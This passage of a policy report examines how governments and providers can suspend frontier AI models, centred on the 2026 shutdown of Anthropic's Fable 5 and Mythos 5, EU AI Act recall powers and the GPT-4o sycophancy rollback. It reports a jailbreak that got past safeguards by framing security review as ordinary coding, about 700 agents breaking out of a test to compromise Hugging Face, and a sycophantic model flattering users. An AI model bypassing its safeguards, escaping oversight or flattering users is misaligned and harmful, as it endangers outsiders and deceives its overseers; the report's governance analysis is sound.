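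The order classed users as foreign by nationality, so it counted a Canadian student in Ohio as foreign but not an American on holiday in Paris. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so the company shut out all users.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials used export controls because they wanted to stop Fable for Americans as well. That is an inference about motive, but it fits the order of events, since officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether before the letter arrived.

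The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that controls on staff access could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The Airbus directive of November 2025 had avoided a similar obstacle to repairs by allowing aircraft to fly to a repair site without passengers. Lutnick did not restore access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June.

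### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers gave Fable software that contained known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review it for security problems, but when they presented the job as ordinary programming, it repaired the flaws. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) attributes this description to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to find a program's weaknesses.

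In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's concerns centred on this ability, according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams use such code to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair works, but an attacker could use it as a starting point. Anthropic disclosed in its 30 June account that the model had written the exploit code. Its statement on the night of the shutdown had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

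Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same tasks. It found that many, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in the report. It also found that every model it tried, eight of which it named, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could get the same help elsewhere, so the suspension removed little of the danger described in the report. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, writing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

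The test has two weaknesses. Anthropic ran it on its own product while that product was off the market. It also measured only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, which may be less than a determined attacker could obtain by the same method. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

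The disagreement was about the safeguards. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Like the imaginary Egret, the underlying model was dangerous without its classifiers, and the question was how much of that ability the bypass had made available. Testers could have measured this by using the bypass to attempt a range of difficult attacks and comparing the results with those of a version without safeguards. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the officials' remarks include such a comparison.

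### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to block it. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. As before, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

The second claim matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a new technique might work much more often.

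Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier used in the repair wrongly flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction looks too pessimistic if Anthropic's figure is correct, but the false alarms support the second.

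CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this secondhand account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly even of the original safeguards, which CAISI's parent department had treated as inadequate. The two judgements could be compatible, since strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

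### Did Anthropic dismiss the risk?

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays another account, from Politico, that describes the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

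Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the models running and that it argued the bypass was minor, but they disagree about what officials offered. Sacks said Anthropic could either fix the problem or withdraw the models, while Anthropic's source said officials demanded that it take the models down within 90 minutes. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in that time, but the company could have paused Fable while it investigated.

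Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Yet by the evening of 12 June it had read a report it believed was the basis of the order. It shared Amazon's report with an outside expert and compared Fable's results with those of other models. The company therefore examined the warning and rejected it. Whether it was wrong to do so depends on how much the bypass released, which neither side has settled in public.

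### Did national defences need more time?

Officials gave a second reason for the shutdown. One said the model had to stay locked down until the government had "hardened" its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Transformer. This is reasonable because a capable hacking model helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders benefit from using it first.

However, this reason does not depend on Amazon's report. If the government's systems were unready on 12 June, they were also unready on 9 June, when by the company's account nobody objected to the release. The shutdown also cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work that had given about 200 firms access to Mythos models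 by early June.

The partial clearance of 26 June fits the argument better because it restored Mythos 5 to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Those organisations had Mythos 5 for only five days before Fable returned to everyone else.

Lutnick's letter gave a third reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Tom's Hardware reports that the news outlet Semafor was told the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. The three reasons are compatible, but each calls for a different remedy. A better classifier would address the bypass, for example, but not a stolen password to Mythos.

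### The dispute over the legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, under the export regulations, allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

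This kind of notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. The department has regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026). Those letters concerned particular customers, while this one covered every foreign national in the world.

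*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the military-intelligence concern, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. The user sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back, and the weights stay there. BIS itself issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

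The government could reply that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers and so copies some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument unconvincing. Export rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it.

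Rozenshtein, who calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face, suggests another legal argument. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, so a dangerous answer from Fable might itself be an export. But most answers are harmless, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate out the dangerous ones, which is also the disputed fact in the safety argument.

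The order lasted less than three weeks and ended before any court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to strike down the order. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Evidence and standards

Critics also objected that the government had published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same ability, when anyone had first warned Anthropic and what would end the restriction. They also offered to hear the answers in a classified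 meeting, since secrecy can be justified when the evidence describes how to attack something.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global's account gives no date or result for a CAISI assessment. If CAISI assessed the bypass before the letter went out, it had less than a day after Amazon's call to do so.

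Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that "is informed" letters do not need such a review. This only partly answers the members of Congress, who had asked about a separate consultation process attached to the emerging-technology power.

Later requests for documents have produced little. On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the government's rules on frontier models (*Complaint*, 2026). BIS had not acknowledged the group's request by then, according to a Protect Democracy (2026) declaration. The criticism about published evidence is therefore well founded, although the government may hold evidence that it has not released.

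The closest thing to a standard came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other models were below Mythos's level and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. From this, developers can roughly tell when the government will take an interest, but not how strong their safeguards must be. Anthropic conceded that the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and it has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

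Without a published standard, suspicions of retaliation were hard to answer. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to the headline of NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Sacks denied any connection between that feud and the export order. But Kahn reported an unnamed source's claim that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer may have inflamed tensions because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", though a reviewer's politics have no bearing on whether a bypass is dangerous.

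### The terms of return

The models came back in two stages. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. The list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense if officials trusted the selected users more than they trusted Fable's filters.

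The letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department had also re-evaluated the risk of diversion.

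None of the three commitments is a test that Fable had to pass. The FAA's directive for the 737 MAX named the software, wiring and other work that each aircraft needed. A comparable order for Fable could have specified how often the new classifier must block the technique and who would check it. Officials may well have found the classifier convincing in private, but another developer could not learn from the reported terms what it would have to do to get a suspended model reinstated.

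Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made such cooperation voluntary. Kessler told the House in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

### A second model, and the limits of one case

OpenAI's experience that month suggests that the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. At the administration's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, and released it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Because the public had not yet begun to use the model, no customer lost a working service. The request came after the Anthropic order, when OpenAI had an obvious reason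 to agree.

Nobody can tell from these events whether the Fable suspension prevented an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a jailbreak leading to a harmful result, but the model had been public for only three days, and an attacker would not have reported one. The suspension probably prevented very little if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, but 18 days without public access may have been valuable if the bypass could have unlocked more of Mythos's ability.

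The order was also easy to enforce because Anthropic could switch off both models itself and, despite objecting publicly, obeyed within hours. Enforcement would have been much harder against a developer that fought the order in court or had already published its models' weights.

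## Who can order a model off the market today?

American officials used export controls to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the United States has no law written for the purpose. The European Union has such a law, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. China, South Korea and Vietnam can also suspend AI services or systems. Most of these powers depend on a breach or an incident, so they are poorly suited to Heron, whose maker broke no rule and whose new ability nobody has yet used to cause harm.

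### How a European case would run

Suppose Heron is on sale in the EU when testers publish its new score of 45%. A case could begin with the AI Act's scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A simple majority of the panel must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not require it to.

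A company that has built a product on Heron could also start a case through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It would have to allege that Heron's maker had broken the Act, whereas the panel only needs to suspect a danger.

The Commission would probably talk to Heron's maker before using any formal power. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice". If they failed, it could turn to four articles of the Act:

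| Article | Power | Possible use against Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain the company's own tests with the new agent software |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Repeat the 100 exercises with and without safeguards |
| 93 | Request safeguards, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall | Have the company limit Heron's security functions to vetted users |
| 101 | Impose a fine | Penalise the company if it does not comply |

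A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The company must answer, and the Commission can fine it for a misleading or incomplete reply.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to tell whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. In July the Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's testers can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the weights, so they could test Heron without its classifiers. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers tried.

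Under Article 93, the Commission can request new safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The harsher measures oddly have the looser test, although EU law's general principle of proportionality would still oblige the Commission to consider milder ones.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments. Heron's maker might promise to put a new classifier on every copy it controls and to pay for independent tests of it. The Commission could make those promises binding and close the matter. Heron's case would probably end this way, because the company would keep its product on sale and the Commission would avoid a court case.

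### What a "request" means

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

However, the Commission cannot switch Heron off itself, and a company that earned more than €300 million from the model in Europe might choose to pay the fine. EU regulators often prevent this with periodic penalty payments, which grow until the company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but it doesn't list a power to impose them.

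It is also slightly unclear whether a request is legally binding. Article 93 uses "decision", the EU law term for a binding act, only for making commitments binding. But the July regulation calls a request for access to a model "a decision requesting access", so the Commission evidently regards that kind of request as binding. If the courts read Article 93 the same way, a request to withdraw Heron would also be binding.

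The company could contest the measure at three points. First, it could object before the Commission acts. *Article 94*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, gives model providers the procedural rights in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an older product safety law. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to respond, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

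The company could ask the EU's courts to annul the Commission's measure, as companies generally can with binding Commission acts. The measure would stay in force during the case unless the court separately agreed to suspend it.

Finally, the company could refuse to comply and fight the fine. The Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company could also see the Commission's file, but only its outside lawyers and experts could read the confidential documents in full. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

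In a case without urgency, the two response periods alone add up to about five weeks, and the evaluation has no fixed length.

In the July regulation, the Commission gave itself a faster procedure for cases where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. This is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency suspension of a frontier model.

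The interim power has two possible weaknesses. The Commission can use it only when there is an apparent breach, and Heron's maker did nothing wrong when it released the model. The Commission could answer that providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to address the new danger would be a breach. The power may also lack a legal basis. The regulation relies on two paragraphs of the Act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for fines. Neither mentions keeping a model off the market, so a company could argue that the Commission had created a power that legislators never granted.

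### Models, systems and open weights

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built on a model. Heron is a model, and a records assistant that the hospital group builds on it is a system. Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. It defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available. Article 93 applies both words to models, but neither definition covers them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not extend either definition to models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

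The gap matters most for copies that other organisations hold. If the definition for systems applies by analogy, recalling Heron means disabling the hospital's copy. On a narrower reading, the company would only have to stop supplying the model. Article 93 allows requests only to providers, so even on the broader reading Heron's maker would have to get the hospital to disable its copy, and their contract might give the maker no right to insist. An airworthiness directive avoids this problem because it binds the aircraft's owner directly.

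The Act's definition of "making available on the market" includes supply free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, so it can cover open weights. If a company published Heron's weights, the Commission could therefore ask it to remove them from its download page. It is less clear whether a university or a hobbyist who published a model would be acting commercially.

Removing the page does not affect copies already downloaded. Under the definition for systems, a recall is a measure that *aims* to disable use, so a company might comply by asking other websites to delete the files and warning the users it knows, even if thousands of copies survived. The Commission could hardly fine the company over copies it cannot reach, though it could ask whether the company had assessed the risks properly before publishing. Ordering the sites that host models to remove them would be more direct,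 but none of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey is addressed to those sites.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The EU's first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 providers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Most recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, so the number of recipients is little indication of how closely it was examining the leading models.

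On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside organisations. In the largest attack Perez describes, about 700 agents broke out of an internal test in July and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that providers should get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to the news agency AFP, which Cornelißen quotes. Regnier was restating the Commission's powers and did not announce a measure against any model.

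Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by 14 October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such attacks. It was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model that escapes before its launch may fall outside the rules. Even if the rules applied, an order to withdraw the model from the market would be useless, because it was never on the market. The Commission would need power over a company's internal use of its models, but Article 93(1)(c), which covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, concerns only their availability to others.

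### American requests without a power to order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The same section states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

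That clause does not create a power, but it also does not cancel powers that exist under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without contradicting the executive order's text. Perez points out that the order does not specify who may halt a model already in use. It gives AI security tasks to several officials, including the Secretary of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director, without putting one in charge. None of them was involved in stopping Anthropic's models.

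OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 had even less legal basis. Perez traces the government's influence to a voluntary agreement that OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Anthropic signed a similar agreement at the time, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. According to news reports cited by Perez, the limited release came around 26 June and the general release on 9 July.

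The public therefore waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6, nearly as long as it had gone without Fable 5. Because the government only made a request, it did not have to state its grounds or hold a hearing, and OpenAI had no order to challenge in court. An informal request can be quick and flexible, but it works only if the company agrees, and outsiders cannot judge whether it is justified.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence continues this voluntary approach. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". An auditor might well discover a problem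 like Heron's, but the accord contains nothing about halting a model, so the company would decide how to respond.

California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Neither state's law gives that authority the power to interrupt the model. Bills in Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act introduced in July, would create such powers.

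### Suspension powers in China, South Korea and Vietnam

China regulates generative AI mainly as a source of information. Under its 2023 Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the fault, for example by training the model further. Regulators may order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. For services offered from abroad, China's internet regulator can ask other bodies to take technical measures, which presumably include blocking.

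Separate Chinese rules for AI that imitates human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and must keep the relevant records. Regulators can suspend new registrations or related services, and can order the provider to stop the whole service if it refuses to correct a problem. These powers apply to the chatbot service, not to the underlying model.

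In South Korea, danger alone is enough to justify an emergency shutdown. Article 60 of the country's 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require one "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The order can apply to users as well as developers and providers, who must comply unless they have good cause not to. A Korean agency could therefore order the hospital group to switch off its own copy of Heron, which the EU's Article 93 does not allow.

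The Korean power has practical limits. The minister responsible can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a company with no reliable way to carry it out. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government could work in an emergency. Heron's new test score might not count as evidence of *imminent* harm, and a hospital that relied on the model for patient care might have good cause to refuse.

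South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require the suspension, recall or reassessment of a system after a serious incident. Heron needs reassessment but has had no incident.

| Law | Who can order the stop | What justifies it | What the order covers |
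|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A finding that it is necessary and appropriate | A model's availability in the EU |
| China, Interim Measures | Relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a breach, or serious circumstances | A service |
| South Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | Any central agency head | Imminent harm to life or body | A system in operation |
| South Korea, AI Act | Science minister | A breach found by an investigation | The activity that breaks the law |
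| Vietnam, AI law | State agencies | A serious incident | A system |

On paper, the European power fits Heron best because it applies to the model itself and doesn't require an incident. It is also untested.

### Forty instruments, seven with binding stops

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments covers national and regional laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. It leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that only ban particular outputs, such as deepfakes. Perez recorded whether each instrument lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to stop something, or requires developers to build in a stopping mechanism. Perez also recorded whether the halt would apply to a running system, a service, sales, or further development.

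Only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement of any of these kinds: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of finding that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label AI-made content. Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to general-purpose models.

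The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. The forty instruments include thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one would raise the share from 17.5% (seven of 40) to 25% (seven of 28). The survey also excludes general laws such as export controls, which the US government used in June. It therefore shows that few AI rules provide for stopping a model, but governments can still find that power in other laws, usually ones that legislators wrote for other purposes.

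Company policies are no substitute for the power to order a model off the market. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay or halt development or withhold a release, but Perez found no provision in them for stopping a model already in use. Microsoft's general AI standard does allow for discontinuing a system that proves unfit for its purpose, but the company can instead correct how the system is marketed and used.

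Perez also tried to find out how much the missing powers matter. Two language models independently classified reported AI incidents under fixed rules, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, 972 involved no stop. In 632 of these, a stop would have been possible but something needed for it was missing. The missing element was legal authority in 506 cases, though that figure depends heavily on Perez's decision to treat harms such as deepfakes as legal gaps. For systems that act with little supervision, however, 30 of 35 gaps were due to missing technology. A new power to suspend such systems would therefore achieve little unless developers also had to build a way of stopping them.

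None of the seven binding instruments has complete rules for how to coordinate a suspension, what to preserve, or how a system can return. China partly covers preservation by requiring records to be stored after a major security threat. In the EU, the companies involved must notify one another and the authorities, but nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped running.

Most of the instruments also depend on the regulated company to recognise the danger. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that a public authority can judge for itself: South Korea's imminent-harm rule and a temporary Vietnamese rule for systems already in use when the law took effect. Other triggers from outside the company generally require that somebody has already detected a breach.

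Coordination is especially difficult with AI agents, because stopping the model may not stop the work it began. Suppose the security firm's agent software uses Heron to scan a client's network. Heron's maker could stop the model from answering, but the software would keep running on the firm's servers, and commands it had already sent could still take effect. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent software, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. No law in the survey provides for action at several of them at once.

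## What does recall mean for a model run on its provider's servers?

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can restrict or stop the model for every user it serves within hours, with or without an order from an authority. But other companies may be running the model too, and switching it off doesn't reverse what users and agents have already done with it. A sudden stop can also harm customers whose services depend on the model.

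### What a provider can do within hours

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted a provider's options into five groups:

| Type of correction | Examples | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block suspicious accounts, or admit only vetted ones | A blocked user may open a new account |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Slows an attacker without stopping them |
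| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers, or shorten the text a model can take in | Can break customers' software |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or remove web browsing and other tools | The provider must know what customers are doing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power or delete the weights | Stops harmless uses too |

A provider can combine these measures. In one example, someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The provider lets only customers with safety-critical uses keep the current model and sends everyone else's requests to the previous generation until it fixes the problem.

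Slowing a model down can be an effective way to limit misuse. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that Anthropic's lowest customer tier can send up to 30,000 tokens a minute and its highest standard tier up to 10 million. In its hacking exercises, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If every token counted towards the limit, an attempt that used all 50 million would take five minutes at the higher rate and about 28 hours at the lower one. An attacker with 28 accounts at the lower rate could finish in about an hour, so the provider also has to detect accounts that are working together.

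### Deciding in advance

How fast a provider can act depends largely on its preparation. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed a four-stage process from cybersecurity, which Heron's maker could follow. During preparation, the company would decide who may order a shutdown and which discoveries should trigger a response, such as Heron writing working code for an attack on a water-treatment plant. During monitoring, it would test the released model, watch for suspicious use and follow up reports from outsiders. In the execution stage, it would confirm the danger, alert the government, contain the problem by blocking accounts or functions, and work on a repair. Recovery would include having outsiders test the repair, compensating customers and finding out why the original review missed the fault.

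O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the value of preparation with an imaginary emergency at night. A model hacks into other customers' requests to get more computing power, and users start receiving answers unrelated to their questions. When the share of bad answers passes 3%, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5am the security team has worked out that somebody or something has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, but the company's plan already gives the team leader authority to shut down the whole model, and the leader does so.

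By 2026 the largest providers had adopted much of the technology for monitoring or controlling a model in use. Ansari rated twenty methods, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service AWS. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already used the underlying technology commercially. All four offered account controls, filters, rate limits and restrictions on agents' actions, but they had only partly adopted an off switch. Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access, and OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model. But the procedures Ansari lists mostly deal with customers who break the rules and with the scheduled retirement of old models, rather than with stopping a popular model for everyone overnight, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

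Ansari also distinguishes having a control from having one that works against a determined opponent. He rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user as capable as an intelligence service. Further training can remove a model's learned refusals, but a separate classifier or an account ban can still work if the provider controls it. These are one researcher's judgements, though a second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed with five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

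### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI used several of these measures in April 2025 without any government order. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the combined effect of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

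OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and Sam Altman said paying users would follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

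Anthropic shut off Fable 5 less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. A rollback is probably slower because the provider has to give every user a working replacement. The GPT-4o rollback was fairly easy because the previous version had been in use only days earlier and lacked the fault, so customers lost little and OpenAI had no reason to resist. The decision would be much harder for a company whose most profitable model had the fault and which had no good version to go back to.

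### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Prompt action like OpenAI's seems to be uncommon. In Perez's incident study, about 80% of cases involved no stop. The study used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit. The copy held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex answer those questions for the other 1,400. The questions covered whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental.

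Perez counted an action as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but Perez did not count the withdrawal as a stop because the harm was already complete.

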